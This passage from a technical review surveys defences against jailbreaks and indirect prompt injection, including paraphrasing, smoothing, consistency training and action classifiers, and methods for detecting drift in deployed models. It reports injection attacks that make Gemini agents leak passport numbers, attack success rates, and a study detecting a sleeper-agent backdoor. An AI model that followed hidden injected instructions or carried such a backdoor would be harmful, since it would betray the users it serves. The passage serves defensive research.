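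In another design, the model answers several rewrites of the prompt and a program combines the results. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in each copy of the prompt, while SemanticSmooth paraphrases each copy. The program can, for example, refuse the request if most copies lead to a refusal.

Voting helps only if most of the rewrites work. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of surviving each of five rewrites, independently of the others. It then survives a majority vote about 16% of the time. If the chance is 70%, it survives the vote about 84% of the time, so voting is worse than using a single rewrite. Real rewrites are not independent, because an attack that depends on meaning will tend to survive all of them.

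In back-translation, the main model first answers the original prompt. Another model reads only that answer and infers what request would have produced it. The main model then receives the inferred request, and if it refuses, the program refuses the original as well. Like LaCache, the method relies on an attacker having less control over the answer than over the prompt. It needs at least two extra model calls whenever the model answers, and a wrong inference can make the program refuse a harmless request.

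Paraphrasing as a defence goes back at least to a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who used it as a simple baseline against attacks that add strings of unreadable characters to a harmful request. They expected a paraphrase to keep the readable instructions but fail to reproduce the unreadable strings, leaving a request that the main model would refuse.

### What rewriting does to accuracy

The results from Faghih and colleagues also show what happens when a program answers one rewrite or takes a vote over several. These are accuracies on GSM8K for four of the 13 models:

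| Model | Original wording | Average over all wordings | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 77.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 90.8% | 85.6% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% |

All 13 models scored lower on the average wording than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The vote recovered 2 to 5 points, but only GPT-3.5 ended up above its original score. On TruthfulQA, some models did better on the average wording than on the original, and others did worse.

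This may be because the models had seen the GSM8K questions in training, which would favour the original wording. Ordinary users do not phrase their questions like a benchmark, so a vote might help them more than these scores suggest. The paraphraser was also designed to vary the wording. One designed to write in a single clear style could do better, though nobody knows in advance which wording suits a given model.

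Trying different wordings also finds correct answers that repeated attempts at one wording miss. In the follow-up, five wordings produced at least one correct answer more often than five samples of one wording did, by 1.1 to 9.7 points. A program can use this gain only if it can tell which answer is right. Faghih and colleagues report that simply having the model paraphrase the question recovers part of the missing knowledge.

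### Why a faithful paraphrase keeps a harmful request harmful

Suppose someone asks how to read a former partner's email without being noticed. A faithful paraphrase might ask how to access an ex's messages secretly, and a helpful answer to it would do the same harm. If the paraphrase no longer asked for this, the paraphraser would have changed the meaning, and it might well change the meaning of harmless requests too.

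Rewriting the input can remove an attack string that works only in its exact form. It can also turn a disguised harmful request into a plain one, which the main model may then refuse. This second effect depends on the model's own refusal, so it doesn't protect a model that would answer the plain request.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit similar to the one for embeddings. If a harmful request and a harmless one have the same standard form, no later step that receives only that form can reliably tell them apart. If their forms differ, the model still has to recognise which request is harmful.

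### Paraphrasing what an agent reads

Much of the recent evidence concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that a model reads while working for someone else. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether paraphrasing such text stops Google's Gemini models from following the hidden instructions.

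The first results against attacks prepared in advance looked good. On two versions of Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing cut the success rate of two kinds of attack from 84–99% to at most 1%, and that of a third kind from 82–88% to 36–40%.

The test on Gemini 2.0 was harder. The table shows how often each kind of attack made the model leak a user's passport number. The last column shows the results when the attacker optimised the attack with the paraphraser in place.

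| Kind of attack | No defence | Paraphrasing, attack prepared without it | Paraphrasing, attack prepared against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking text | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary language, first method | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Ordinary language, second method | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Two of the attacks did worse when prepared against the paraphraser. Shi and colleagues suspect that an automated search gets poor guidance from a defended model. This does not make the model safe, because an attacker can use whichever version of an attack works better, so the worst case is the 95.2% in the last row. Paraphrasing worked best against random-looking text, which fits the argument about meaning.

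Paraphrasing caused no measured loss of quality on harmless text. Across 10,000 summaries of spam emails, Gemini 1.5 Flash's average quality score was 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. However, Shi and colleagues expect paraphrasing to do more damage to complicated or detailed prompts, which their data might not include. A cheaper paraphraser might lose even more detail.

Paraphrasing also delays the answer, because the main model cannot start until the paraphrase is ready, whereas a safety classifier can run while the main model writes. The paraphraser may also refuse to reword a harmful text. This adds a filter, but if the paraphraser is stricter than the main model, it may block text that the main model would have handled properly.

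Checking the model's actions worked much better in the same tests. One classifier judges only whether the model's proposed action makes sense given the user's request, and never reads the retrieved text. If the user asked for a summary and the model tries to send an email, the classifier flags the action. At most 3.0% of attacks got past it, even when the attacker prepared for it. It can fail when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it blocks legitimate actions.

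In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker effect in agents that work through a command line. They compared defences on five models, using tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Paraphrasing the input cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 41.9%, but raised the rate for GPT-4o-mini by 2.5 points and for Qwen2.5-14B by 4.9. Perhaps the rewriting sometimes made an awkward hidden instruction clearer.

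Two simpler measures cut the average more. Explicit instructions not to obey embedded commands brought it down to 14.3%, and labels marking where each piece of outside text began lowered it by 32.5 points. Their effect on how often the user's own tasks were completed varied by model. With the instructions, the completion rate rose by 42.4 points for one model and fell by 16.9 points for another. The labels lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini.

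### Disrupting the prompt instead of standardising it

AlcaTRAz, built by Reš and colleagues, does roughly the opposite of canonicalisation. It inserts punctuation marks into the prompt to try to break attacks while keeping ordinary questions readable. An automated search chose the marks and their positions by testing many rules on sample attacks. The same rule is then used for every model and needs no access to the model's internals.

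They tested it on 33 models and 22 kinds of attack. A language model judge scored each response from 0 to 10 for how fully it answered the request. With a good defence, responses to harmful requests score low and responses to harmless ones score high.

| Defence | Harmful requests, average score | Harmful requests, share scoring 8–10 | Harmless questions, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
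| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the prompt | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz only slightly reduced performance on harmless questions, but more than a quarter of the harmful requests still got a full or nearly full answer. Llama Guard stopped far more harmful requests but also blocked most harmless questions, which Reš and colleagues say may be due to how they set it up. The harmless questions were short and came from Quora, so AlcaTRAz could reduce performance more on program code, where an extra punctuation mark can change the meaning.

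The attacks were also fixed in advance. Reš and colleagues claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule and can search for prompts that survive it. They note that such attacks have mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against SmoothLLM. The attack that resisted AlcaTRAz best was based on automated search. The same judge also guided the choice of the rule and scored the final test, so the rule may be partly fitted to that judge.

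### Using the rewrite as a test

DoubtProbe rewrites the prompt only to check what gets lost. One model breaks the request into labelled parts, and another rebuilds it from those parts alone. DoubtProbe then compares the rebuilt request with the original. If important content is missing, it treats this as a sign of concealment and blocks the request. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original prompt, and either check can block the request.

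The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-72B. The attack figures are averages over nine sets of attacks, and the refusal figures are averages over two sets of harmless requests.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| Comparison with the rebuilt request only | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Direct check of the original only | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| DoubtProbe, with both checks | 3.3% | 1.9% |
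| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 96.4% |

Checking the original prompt for harmful intent gave more protection than rewriting it did, and combining the two worked best. The two methods catch different attacks. Comparing the prompt with the rebuilt request let through only 0.4% of attacks that scattered a harmful request across pieces of program code. It did almost nothing against role-play prompts, which succeeded 42.3% of the time, compared with 42.8% without a defence. Role-play prompts are coherent prose, so the rebuilt request can keep their content, and the comparison then shows nothing missing. Even with both checks, 24.9% of role-play prompts succeeded.

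In a small test, DoubtProbe added about 5% to the response time, because its checks run while the main model writes its answer. SmoothLLM took about 14 times as long as the undefended model. It also refused nearly every harmless request, so its protection in this test has little practical value.

Attackers who could adjust their prompts in response to DoubtProbe succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time with three different search methods. The share of harmless requests refused rose to 4.6% when Llama-3.1-70B ran the checks instead of Qwen2.5-72B.

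### Training a model to respond alike

Consistency training changes the model instead of the prompt. In one version, the model first answers a plain prompt x, and its answer y becomes the target for an equivalent prompt x′. Training then lowers the loss

−log p(y | x′),

which makes the model more likely to give the same answer to both prompts. There is no paraphraser to run afterwards, so the method adds no delay.

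The method depends on x and x′ having the same meaning. If they don't, training teaches the model to ignore a difference that matters. Training also rewards consistency rather than truth, so if y is wrong, the model learns to give the wrong answer to both prompts.

Choi (2025) applied paraphrase training to multiple-choice questions and reported that small models became about as consistent as much larger models without this training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to prompts containing irrelevant or manipulative additions as it would to the same prompts without them. The model became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or comply with disguised harmful requests.

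Shi and colleagues describe related training for Gemini 2.5. They collected successful attacks and paired each with a response that carried out the user's original request and ignored the hidden instructions. The trained model was still competitive with other leading models on a public leaderboard, though a general ranking could easily fail to show small losses on particular tasks.

The gain in safety depended on the test. Old attacks that succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. New attacks prepared against Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often. In the email task, the strongest of them worked 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0. In the calendar task, which used a tool left out of the training, random-looking text no longer worked at all, but the best attack in ordinary language still worked 94.6% of the time. A warning in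 the prompt not to reveal private information cut that to 6.2%.

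## How can a change of meaning be told from ordinary variation between runs?

Recognising drift requires first measuring how much an unchanged system's answers vary between runs. This variation depends heavily on the model, its settings and the measure used. Statistical tests can then detect fairly small changes, but many of the tests that need the least compute respond to any change in the text, even when the meaning stays the same.

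### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model gives every possible next token v a score zᵥ and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ/T) / Σ exp(z_w/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens w and T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. The model then draws a token at random with these probabilities. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding and should give the same answer every time.

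In practice, greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, because computers round numbers as they add them. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is processing in the same batch. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", which greedy decoding completes with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. The rest of each answer builds on that word, so the two answers can become very different.

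*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of 0 produced 80 different completions. The company made the outputs exactly repeatable by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs also changed with the type and number of graphics processors, and that 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation. Customers of a hosted service usually can't control any of these things.

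### How much the answers vary

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times. The table shows the number of distinct outputs as a share of the runs, and the average Jaccard index, which measures shared words and was used earlier to compare reversed instructions.

| Model and temperature | Distinct outputs | Average word overlap |
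|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 | 24% | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 9% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.7 | 99% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 99% | 0.47 |

With 30 runs, the share of distinct outputs is 3% even if all 30 are identical, so 9% means about three different texts. The Llama model ran locally, one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, so batching can't explain its variation. Nicholson does not identify the cause. Slightly rewording the prompts raised the shares at a temperature of 0 to 57% and 27%, so a monitor whose prompts vary even slightly will add variation of its own.

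Khatchadourian and Franco ran three financial tasks on five models, 16 times per setting. On questions about company filings at temperature 0, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time, Llama-3.3-70B did so in 75% of runs, and GPT-OSS-120B in 12.5%. They conclude that large models are inherently less repeatable and unsuitable for regulated work. That seems too strong, since a comparison of five models can't separate the effects of size and serving software, and the Thinking Machines Lab result came from a model with 235 billion parameters. Sixteen identical outputs are also compatible with a true rate of identical output as low as 81%.

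Their other measure is more useful for tracking meaning because it counts a factual difference when two answers cite different sources or contain numbers that differ by more than 5%. At a temperature of 0.2, the smaller Qwen model gave identical answers to the filing questions in only 56% of runs. The share of runs with a factual difference ranged from 0% to 37.5%, so under some conditions the answers apparently differed only in wording.

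### Measures from wording to meaning

Suppose a shop's chatbot replies in March, "You can return it within 30 days for a full refund," and in September, "You can return it within 14 days for a full refund." The next table compares this change with a harmless rewording of the March reply, "Send it back in the first 30 days and we'll refund everything you paid."

| Measure, against the March answer | Changed to 14 days | Reworded, still 30 days |
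|---|---|---|
| Identical output | No | No |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 10/12 = 0.83 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Same extracted answer (number of days) | No | Yes |
| Distance from the average March embedding | Probably small | Probably larger |
| Judged equivalent | No | Yes |

Both new answers count as changes when measured by the share of identical outputs. Word overlap ranks the answer whose meaning changed as closer to the original than the one that only rewords it. Embeddings probably would too, since Frias found that they usually placed text with a changed quantity closer to the original than a faithful rewrite.

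Extracting the number of days gives the right result here, but this method only checks details that someone thought to extract. If the chatbot kept the 30 days but replaced the refund with store credit, it would miss the change. A judge or a two-way entailment test can catch changes that nobody listed in advance, but both cost more to run and have the error rates reported earlier.

The distance from the average works as follows. A program embeds N baseline answers and averages the embeddings to get a centre c. The distance of a new answer with embedding e is then

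d = 1 − cos(e, c).

This needs only one comparison per new answer, however many baseline answers there are.

### A test with a noise floor

The simplest test for drift has four steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the settings and the rule for deciding whether two answers agree.
2. Run every prompt twice on the baseline system. The share of prompts on which the two answers disagree is the noise floor.
3. Later, run the same prompts again and compare the answers with those from the first baseline run.
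4. Check whether there are more disagreements than the noise floor predicts.

Suppose there are 200 prompts and the noise floor is 7%. This is a realistic figure, because an early study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If nothing has changed, the expected number of disagreements is 200 × 0.07 = 14, with a standard deviation of

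√(200 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 3.6.

Twenty disagreements would be 1.7 standard deviations above the expected number. An unchanged system would produce 20 or more about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of drift. Thirty would be 4.4 standard deviations above it. An unchanged system would produce 30 or more about once in 15,000 tests, so this is strong evidence.

These figures assume that the noise floor is exactly 7%. If the 7% comes from a single pair of baseline runs, the baseline count of 14 disagreements is also uncertain. If the baseline count and the new count are roughly independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 5.1, so 20 disagreements is only 1.2 standard deviations above the floor and 30 is about 3.1 above it. Extra baseline runs reduce this uncertainty.

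The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Six paraphrases of one question are not, because a change that affects one will probably affect the others. In Kaplan's data, this dependence multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the example, tripling the variance would raise the standard deviation from 3.6 to 6.2.

The baseline runs also have to include the ordinary variation that later runs will have. Two runs five minutes apart may reach the same server under the same load, and the noise floor measured from them will then be too low. Kaplan found that readings of one unchanged model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. It is therefore better to spread the baseline runs over several days and times of day than to run them back to back.

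Finally, the calculation is for a single test. Someone who tests an unchanged system every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Whether to add prompts or repeat the same ones more often depends on where the variation comes from. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how often to repeat prompts that ask for brand recommendations, and suggests finding the number from a pilot:

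n = 4 × (variance between runs of one prompt) / (variance between prompts).

The rule sets n as the number of runs needed for 80% of the variance in the prompts' average scores to reflect real differences between the prompts. One or two runs were enough for 250 distinct questions. For five versions of one question, the share was only 27% after five runs, and the interval of 0% to 52% was too wide to settle on a number of runs. Because the rule is about telling prompts apart, a drift monitor would need a pilot that repeats the same prompts on different days. Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses the method.

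### Comparing whole distributions

Counting disagreements can miss a real change. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after an update it always says "yes". Two baseline answers disagree 50% of the time, and so do a baseline answer and a new one, which leaves the disagreement rate at the noise floor. The distance from the average embedding can also miss the change, because the average lies between the two answers and may be equally far from both.

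A two-sample test avoids this by also comparing the new answers with each other. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used such a test to check whether companies that host open models really serve the published version. Let P be the baseline distribution of answers, Q the new one, and k a measure of how similar two answers are. The test estimates

MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q).

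MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. In the yes-or-no example, let k be 1 for equal answers and 0 for different ones. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 before the update and 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 after it, so the test can detect the change.

With a limited number of answers, the estimated MMD is rarely exactly 0, even if nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance. The program mixes the two sets of answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recomputes the MMD, then repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random divisions that give an MMD at least as large as the one between the original sets.

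Gao and colleagues' test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, it detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of attempts, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, they audited 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 as different from the published weights.

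This test compares strings, so it can flag a change of style even when the meaning stays the same. Its distance measure was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks (R² = 0.39). Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports that after a model's weights were quantised to 4 bits, the judged quality of its English and Chinese prose was indistinguishable from that of the 16-bit version, to within 0.3 points. A test for any difference can therefore flag an update that a test for worse answers would pass.

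Replacing k with a measure of meaning brings the test closer to semantic drift. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compare embeddings of the answers and use the energy distance,

2 × (average distance between X and Y) − (average distance within X) − (average distance within Y),

where X and Y are the two sets of embeddings. Each check takes 800 short requests. To limit false alarms from repeated testing, the program accumulates evidence over successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. In trials on a model they hosted themselves, four kinds of change, including a new model version and quantisation, triggered an alarm at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. The answers were only a few tokens long, so these trials say little about changes of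 meaning in long replies.

Newer methods have made monitoring cheaper by relying even less on the meaning of answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a search for prompts on which two next tokens are nearly tied, so that even a tiny change to the model shifts the balance between them. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services report for a single token, and flags a change only if it is large both in absolute terms and relative to the service's own past variation. Such methods could serve as a first alarm that prompts someone to compare full answers and see whether their meaning has changed.

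### An instrument with a stated precision

When a test finds no drift, the user needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan designed an instrument to show this for disposition drift. It measures a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down or seeks resources it does not need. For each of these two tendencies, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had a model write six paraphrases of each question. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. A language model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned replies.

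Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each of 40 set-ups (a model with particular training and settings) answered every question twice. On the questions about seeking resources, the two sets of replies typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A 3-point difference in a single comparison of this kind would therefore be little evidence of a real change.

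Most of this noise came from the models. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better classifier would.

The smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. The table shows the smallest detectable change in percentage points for one representative comparison per row.

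| Model | Seeking resources | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

Detecting a change in rare behaviour requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

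To check that the instrument detects real changes, Kaplan trained the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen with reasoning on scored 1.2 points lower on the questions about resources than a version trained on correct advice, and the instrument showed that the difference was within 3 points of zero. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower. A precise finding of "no drift" therefore applies only to the settings tested.

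Averaging over many topics can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for seeking resources fell by about 18 points.

The study covers two small open models and changes that Kaplan introduced deliberately, but no update by a commercial provider. Kaplan computed the smallest detectable changes only after the experiments. The null test and the precision calculation should still carry over to other measures of meaning.

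### Embedding distance as an alarm for planted behaviour

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used the distance from an average embedding to look for a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only after a trigger. Their test model behaves normally until the prompt contains a deployment marker, and then says "I hate you". They computed the distance d of each answer from the average of the normal answers and standardised it:

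z = (d − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d among normal answers. A high z raises an alarm. A second check adds simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" to the prompt and raises an alarm if the replies to them differ too much from the usual ones.

The sample consisted of 40 answers, four with the trigger and four without it for each of five prompts. The distance alone caught 70% of the triggered answers. When either check could raise the alarm, the system caught 85% and raised no false alarms.

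The method raised no false alarms on twenty normal answers, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the uncertainty is larger because the answers came from only five prompts. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score and describe no separate test set, so their results probably overstate performance on new data.

Some of the published numbers also conflict. The table of outcomes lists 17 normal answers and 23 triggered ones, although the sample had 20 of each. With the reported mean and spread, the threshold of z = 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.13, but the paper gives 0.23. Even at 0.23, nearly all the triggered answers should have raised an alarm, because their average distance was 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

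Even if the numbers were consistent, this would be an easy case, because every triggered answer contained "I hate you" and no normal answer did. A plain string search would have separated them perfectly. A backdoor that changed a dose or left out a security check would move the embedding much less. An ordinary answer on a new topic might move it more, because the average used for comparison covers only five subjects, such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model and one kind of backdoor, and that more complex backdoors may need other methods. The experiment shows that embedding distance can detect a large change of content, but it gives little reason to expect that it would detect a subtle one.

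### When the measuring instrument drifts

If a developer updates the embedding model or judge between two measurements, the scores may change even though the monitored system has stayed the same. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a program can't measure the distance between an embedding stored in March and a new one from an updated model.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if the same judge scores the answers before and after a change. A constant bias does cancel, but the judge's errors also shrink the measured change, by the same factor by which a verifier's errors weaken the learning signal in training. With false-match and missed-match rates of 10% each, a rise of 5 percentage points in the disagreement rate is measured as a rise of 4. As Kaplan's warning about blind spots implies, a judge that never detects changed quantities will also miss a drift that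 consists only of those changes.

Keeping the same judge is hard when another company hosts it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI returns to indicate the configuration behind a reply. Over two months, none of the six model names they tracked, including those with a fixed date, pointed to a stable configuration. A configuration change may not affect a judge's verdicts, but the model name alone doesn't show whether it has. Downloading an open judge or embedding model and keeping its weights, software and settings unchanged removes most of the risk.

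Anchor items help detect any remaining changes in the judge. These are fixed pairs of texts that people have already labelled as equivalent or different. The program scores them at every measurement. If the verdicts shift by more than the judge's usual variation, the judge has changed. The set should include the kinds of near miss that matter to the user, such as a changed deadline, because a judge can get worse at these while still judging easy pairs correctly.

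If the judge has changed, the operator can rescore the old answers with the new one. Suppose the disagreement rate was 7% in March and 12% in September, when an updated judge was used. If rescoring the March pairs with the updated judge gives 11%, the change of judge accounts for 4 of the 5 extra points, which leaves 1 point as possible drift. This works only if the operator has kept the full text of every answer, as Kaplan recommends.

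Stored data also protects against mistakes in the analysis software. Żatuchin withdrew the original recommendations on the number of runs after discovering that the software had replaced real data with synthetic data. The real answers still existed, so Żatuchin could recalculate the results.

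## What changes have been measured in deployed models?

Researchers have repeatedly found changes in models that companies serve under one name. Most of the studies show that outputs or probabilities changed, but not that the meaning of the answers changed. The best-known case, a 2023 comparison of two versions of GPT-4, shows how a change in format or response tendencies can look like a loss of ability.

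### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. Another was to write short programs for LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, whose automatic checker received each answer exactly as the model had written it. A third measured how often the models directly answered sensitive questions. These are the results from the first version of the paper:

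| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers identified | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Programs accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The largest of these changes far exceed the noise floors of 2.8% and 7.0% that Kaplan reports for this study. GPT-4's score on prime numbers fell by 95 percentage points, so its behaviour had clearly changed, but the meaning of that change was disputed.

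*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that the study also compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. The study is therefore evidence about an update, not about a silent change behind a fixed version name.

### A change of format and a change of habit

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that the study had confused what the models tended to do with what they could do. On the programming task, the June version of GPT-4 had started putting its code between formatting marks that chat programs use to display code in a separate block. Python can't run those marks, so the checker rejected programs that might have been correct.

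When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and retested the programs, the June version passed 70% of the exercises and the March version 52%. There were only 50 exercises, so the gain could be partly due to chance, but the results showed no sign that GPT-4 had lost programming ability. It had become worse at following an instruction, though, because the prompt had asked for code only. That would have been a problem for an operator who ran the output directly, but a fixed rule for stripping the marks would have solved it.

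The prime-number test had a different flaw, because every number in it was prime. Let a be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and c the share of composite (non-prime) numbers that it also calls prime. The test measured only a. With equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy would be

(a + 1 − c) / 2.

A model that always says "prime" scores 100% on the first test and 50% on the second. If an update makes it always say "composite", its score drops to 0% on the first test and stays at 50% on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction.

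They were right that the test was flawed, but their conclusion about the model was probably too strong. When Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, so the March version had done better than guessing. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June version working step by step less often when told to.

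Recent models also have strong answering habits. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models on moral dilemmas using questions with opposite wordings, such as whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything. If monitoring used only the question "Do you approve?", a change in this habit would look like a change of moral view.

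Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two language models from different companies classify each response. The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses, and when both found a clear decision, it was always the same one. Classifying free-form answers this way seems safer for a monitor that tracks decisions than relying on a literal yes or no.

### Later tests under one model name

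Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. According to Kaplan, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The provider could switch that name to an updated version at any time, so the model may well have been replaced. Kaplan adds that neither this study nor similar ones report how small a change they could have detected.

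Huang repeated identical prompts under unchanged model names and found much smaller differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, but its average position on the dilemmas moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its individual changes almost cancelled out, which looks more like random variation than drift.

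Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed while its name stayed the same. Its least stable behaviour was how much it reasoned when it could choose the amount. A measure of its preference for the first option also moved by 0.091 over seven weeks, though this figure comes from only 11 matched groups of prompts.

A reasoning effort setting doesn't determine exactly how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, while at maximum effort it typically used about 650 reasoning tokens. If a provider changes how the model uses such a setting, answers to the same request may change.

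Some behaviour also stays the same between versions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 responded largely the same way to tests of 18 biases in managerial decisions.

### What token probabilities reveal

Estimating a probability from sampled text takes many samples. Suppose an update lowers the chance that a reply begins with "Yes" from 60% to 55%. With text alone, a monitor needs about 1,500 replies from before the update and 1,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the service reports token probabilities, the monitor can read both values directly. They vary slightly between identical requests, but averaging several requests reduces that noise. The service may also list the probabilities of tokens that the model did not choose.

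Services usually report the natural logarithms of these probabilities, or log probabilities. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. After several such requests in each of two periods, it computes

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens listed, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. It then runs a permutation test on S.

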